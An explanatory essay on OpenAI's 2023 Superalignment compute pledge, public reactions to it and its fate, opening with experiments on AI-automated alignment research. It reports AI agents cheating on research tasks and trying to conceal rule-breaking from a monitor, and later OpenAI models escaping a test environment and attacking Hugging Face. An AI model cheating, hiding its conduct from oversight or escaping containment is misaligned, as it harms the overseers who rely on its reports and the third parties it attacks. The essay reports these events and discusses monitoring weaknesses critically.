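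In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a weaker AI cannot usefully align a stronger one. However, the test covered only the ten faults that the benchmarks measured, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

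Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because research on them is safer to automate. A benchmark measures whether a method works, so the result does not depend on a person spotting a subtle error in Claude's reasoning. The circularity objection is strongest where no such benchmark exists, and the experiments do not answer it there. Even with benchmarks, the experiments required some trust in the model. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and another instance of it checked the transcripts for cheating, so the monitor probably shares any blind spot the researcher has. The monitor found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and some agents had tried to conceal that they were breaking the rules.

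The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests moving from measurable work to the rest by using AI for a great deal of experimental research, then using the results to automate conceptual research safely. It gives the approach "a real shot" but considers failure plausible. The approach is close to Leike's original idea, and people would still need some way to recognise good conceptual work.

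OpenAI is still trying to build an automated researcher, though now for AI research in general. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the company announced in September 2026 that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The day before, it had acknowledged another incident of misalignment. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents for each human workday. This figure measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace, and people still decide what needs doing.

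In July 2023, OpenAI planned to use an automated researcher to help solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027. It now hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after that deadline.

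## Did commenters believe the promise of 20% of compute, and was it kept?

OpenAI worded the compute pledge in two ways. In the summary under the headline, it announced the new team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would use the compute over four years to solve superintelligence alignment, and that it expected "many teams to contribute". Anyone who read only the summary would assume the compute was for the Superalignment team, but the longer wording commits OpenAI only to spending it on the problem.

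### How much compute was it?

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge does not grow with the company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 units over the four years, the pledge would be 20 units, or 2% of the total.

Even the figure of 20 units depends on how one counts. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, that OpenAI never set clear metrics (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). The team did not know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The table calculates these possibilities with invented figures, assuming that OpenAI's total use rises from 100 units in the first year to 400 in the fourth.

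| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of secured compute each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 2% |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 2% |
| 20% of secured compute each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 8% |
| 20% of everything OpenAI uses | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 200 | 20% |

In the 80-unit reading, secured compute means chips that can do 100 units of work every year, while in the 20-unit readings it means a fixed amount of compute that gets used up.

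OpenAI's wording rules out the 200-unit reading, but many people understood the pledge that way. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Shapira also left out the words "secured to date" in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed those words and expected the pledge to be "a tiny fraction" of what OpenAI would have secured four years later.

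Promising a fixed amount of compute with no schedule also gives a company a reason to wait, since computing tends to get cheaper. Waiting would have hurt this team in particular, because experiments run on compute that arrived in the last of its four years would finish too late to change the plan.

### Why did commenters think OpenAI had made the pledge?

One LessWrong commenter said the announcement made them more hopeful than they had been "in a long time", and knew of no clearer sign from a major lab "that they actually care". They hoped DeepMind and Anthropic would try to leapfrog it. When someone objected that companies should not compete over safety, the commenter replied that labs might work harder on alignment to avoid looking less responsible than their rivals. When asked whom the labs would be trying to impress, the commenter suggested potential recruits. Another reader said they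 would be more likely to apply to a company that seemed responsible, and would work harder there for less pay.

That exchange makes it harder to tell whether the pledge was sincere or just publicity. OpenAI was openly using the post to hire, but a company that really wanted to solve alignment would also need to hire. If the pledge helped attract people at lower pay, those people had a stronger claim to see it honoured.

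The harshest reading came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who called the effort "cynical PR window-dressing". The commenter argued that OpenAI had defined alignment as a problem that needed more capable AI, which let it keep building more capable AI in the name of safety. An ethical company, the commenter said, would stop capabilities research until it had solved alignment. Shapira also wanted a pause. But no new team of any size could have met that standard, so failing to meet it is little evidence of whether OpenAI intended to provide the promised compute. Another commenter replied that OpenAI might sincerely believe that reckless developers would build AGI if it did not. A company with that belief would continue both capabilities and alignment research, as OpenAI did.

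Another argument in the same discussion was that the team could do harm even if OpenAI was sincere, by absorbing the best engineers and convincing everyone else that the problem was being handled. On Lemmy, a network of small discussion sites, someone dismissed the talk of superintelligence as mainly hype, comparing it to self-driving cars, which had been described as five years away since 2016.

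In a later LessWrong exchange, two participants disagreed about whether to call the team "safety-washing". One thought that Sutskever, Leike and their allies had wanted the team for its own sake, while Altman's side had wanted or tolerated it, perhaps for the publicity. The other answered that the term was fair for the whole effort if Altman's side could drive the safety side out and then cut the work. The first participant objected that a pure publicity effort would have been aimed at policymakers, most of whom had never heard of Superalignment, and would not have included niche research on governance. I find this objection persuasive about why the team existed, but it does not show that the team's supporters could protect its budget.

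The suspicion that OpenAI wanted favourable regulation came up in the same exchange. The argument was that a record of doing more than was required would help OpenAI keep control of its research if the government tried to nationalise or ban it. A related complaint appeared in manveerc's *OpenAI Grove* (2025), a thread about an OpenAI programme for aspiring founders. echelon thought the worst thing OpenAI had done was to seek rules that only a handful of companies could meet. atleastoptimal replied that most proposed rules would restrict the largest models, and so would affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before any smaller company. moregrist wanted some regulation, but suspected a competitive motive whenever a single company was pushing for it. They were arguing about OpenAI's lobbying, and someone could agree with echelon about that and still expect OpenAI to pay for the research.

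### What happened to the compute?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and told him the news. After the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in it. Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never came back to work and had no role in directing the team after that month, despite reports that he was leading it remotely.

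Sutskever formally left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also gave as a reason for leaving that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which made the research harder and harder to do.

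Kahn's article appeared the same month. Six people familiar with the team's work told him its compute never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share in the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team still published its weak-to-strong study, but one source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

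All six sources were anonymous, and people who worked with a disappointed team may share its view. They had reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never done so and was changing the terms. Leike's public complaint agrees with the sources' accounts. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

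The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began, which bears on whether OpenAI had been sincere. Five said access got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. That fits a company that made a promise in good faith and stopped caring about it once its internal politics changed. The sixth said the shortage had been there from the start, which could mean that OpenAI's leaders never planned to provide the chips, or simply that the company was disorganised, since nobody had settled what the 20% meant.

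Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach based on rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". This approach put more weight on models under development and less on theoretical work for much more powerful models.

That summer, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about the pledge. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research or, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold the promise, NDTV reported. OpenAI wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team.

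The announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But the letter changed the purpose of the compute from superintelligence alignment to "AI safety". Under the broader label, OpenAI could count its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, which it would have paid for anyway. Its answer on compute included no figure for what it had spent.

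In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more specific number in an investigation of Altman for *The New Yorker*. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, they found that the team got 1–2% of compute. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi answered "No trust" to the investigation's headline, which asked whether Altman could be trusted.

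The 1–2% figure is damning, but comparing it directly with 20% is too simple. In the table, a company that kept its pledge would spend only 2% of its four-year total on alignment. But the team worked for only the first ten months or so, before most of the growth in that example. At an even pace it would have received about 5% of compute in the first year, so 1–2% is well short. That figure fits the pledge only if most of the compute was due in the final year, and OpenAI had dissolved the team by then.

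OpenAI failed to give the team what nearly everyone thought it had promised. It is still unclear whether OpenAI has broken the literal pledge, because the four years it covers end in July 2027. OpenAI announced the percentage but not how much compute it had secured, so outsiders can't calculate how much it promised the team.

### How did Hacker News take the dissolution?

The most substantial argument on Hacker News after the dissolution was that a separate safety team never works. The commenter who made it claimed to have scaled engineering organisations from tens of people to thousands. They argued that if one team is responsible for a product's value and another for its risks, the second has no reason to care whether the product succeeds. It either obstructs everyone or is ignored, as happens with security and compliance. The commenter concluded that the teams that build products should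 manage their own risks, and that managers should hold them to it. Another commenter compared the arrangement to a carmaker with one team to make the car go and another to avoid killing the passengers.

Someone answered that a company with a potentially catastrophic technology needs people who can use their authority "without regard for business value". The first commenter replied that without business value there is no company, and that the best outcome for such a team would be to destroy the company, which had "kinda" almost happened. Someone also cited Boeing as an example of internal checks collapsing under commercial pressure.

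The carmaker comparison works for risks in existing products, but Superalignment was research on systems that nobody had built, so no product team could be responsible for their risks. Another commenter described the team's role more accurately by comparing it to academic security research and asking whether its members had published. Still, the warning that others would ignore a central team matches what Kahn's sources described. The team had to ask for chips from executives who also had products to run, and it could not overrule them.

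Others thought the dissolution showed what OpenAI really believed about the danger of its technology. One commenter thought OpenAI had talked up the danger to make its technology seem powerful, and was now big enough to "end that charade". Another thought that OpenAI either did not believe its technology was very dangerous or did not care, and liked neither possibility. A reply called the hype theory conspiratorial and pointed to the scientists who had written that they could not control a superintelligence. Sutskever and Leike may well have believed this while others at OpenAI found it a useful thing to say, so the dissolution cannot settle what the company as a whole believed.

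OpenAI continued to work on safety. Its board formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations, according to the notice listed under *‘AI safety’ tag*, a bibliography on Gwern Branwen's site. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026 that about 200 people there worked on safety, including an alignment team and a Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks. OpenAI won the case in May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk had sought changes such as Altman's removal, and the verdict did not decide whether the company had kept its compute pledge. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to AGI alignment.

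In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both the report and OpenAI's denial. OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate risks, which is close to the structure the Hacker News manager had recommended. Constantin says the drawback is that no single team considers all the risks together.

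The change came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Its new safety monitoring added about 20% compute overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

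The 20% monitoring overhead matches the 2023 figure by coincidence, and monitoring today's models is different work from finding out how to align superintelligence. But under OpenAI's letter to the senators, monitoring would still count toward the pledge. In the invented units, a 20% overhead on just 100 units of work would use up a 20-unit pledge.

### Was the distrust a good forecast?

People who suspected in July 2023 that the team would not get the compute it was promised were right. They deserve less credit if they would have said the same about a promise that OpenAI later kept.

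In the *OpenAI Grove* thread, which was only about a founders' programme, atleastoptimal complained that "almost every parent comment" (one that starts a branch of the discussion) was negative. makk defended cynicism as a rational default towards people chasing the biggest prize in the history of capitalism. chrishare said Meta and Anthropic attracted less criticism "for a reason", and mentioned Leike's account of why he had left OpenAI. mrcwinn wrote, "Skepticism is healthy. Cynicism is exhausting." fragmede added that people who comment on a Saturday morning are not a random sample of the site's users.

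Suppose, to invent some figures again, that OpenAI breaks four promises in ten. A reader who wants to know whether a hostile thread is a warning about one promise can use Bayes' rule:

odds of a broken promise after seeing the thread = odds before × (share of broken promises that drew hostility ÷ share of kept promises that drew hostility)

If 95% of each kind drew hostile threads, the last term is 1 and the chance stays at 40%. If the shares were 95% and 80%, the chance would rise to 44%. When commenters are hostile to nearly every announcement, their hostility to any one of them is almost no evidence about it, even if its promise is later broken.

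This does not make the distrust unreasonable. The people who answered atleastoptimal mostly defended the figure of four in ten, or a higher one, by pointing to OpenAI's record, and a bad record is a good reason to expect the next promise to be broken. But some of what they cited in 2025, including Leike's departure, had not yet happened in July 2023. Readers then had less evidence, though they could point to OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins.

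Doubts about the pledge itself were more useful. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who looked at "currently secured compute" found a weakness that anyone could check that day and that would have existed even if OpenAI's leaders were honest. Readers could also have asked for the yearly schedule, or who would decide if the team and a product launch needed the same chips. Ten months later, Kahn's sources described problems with both.
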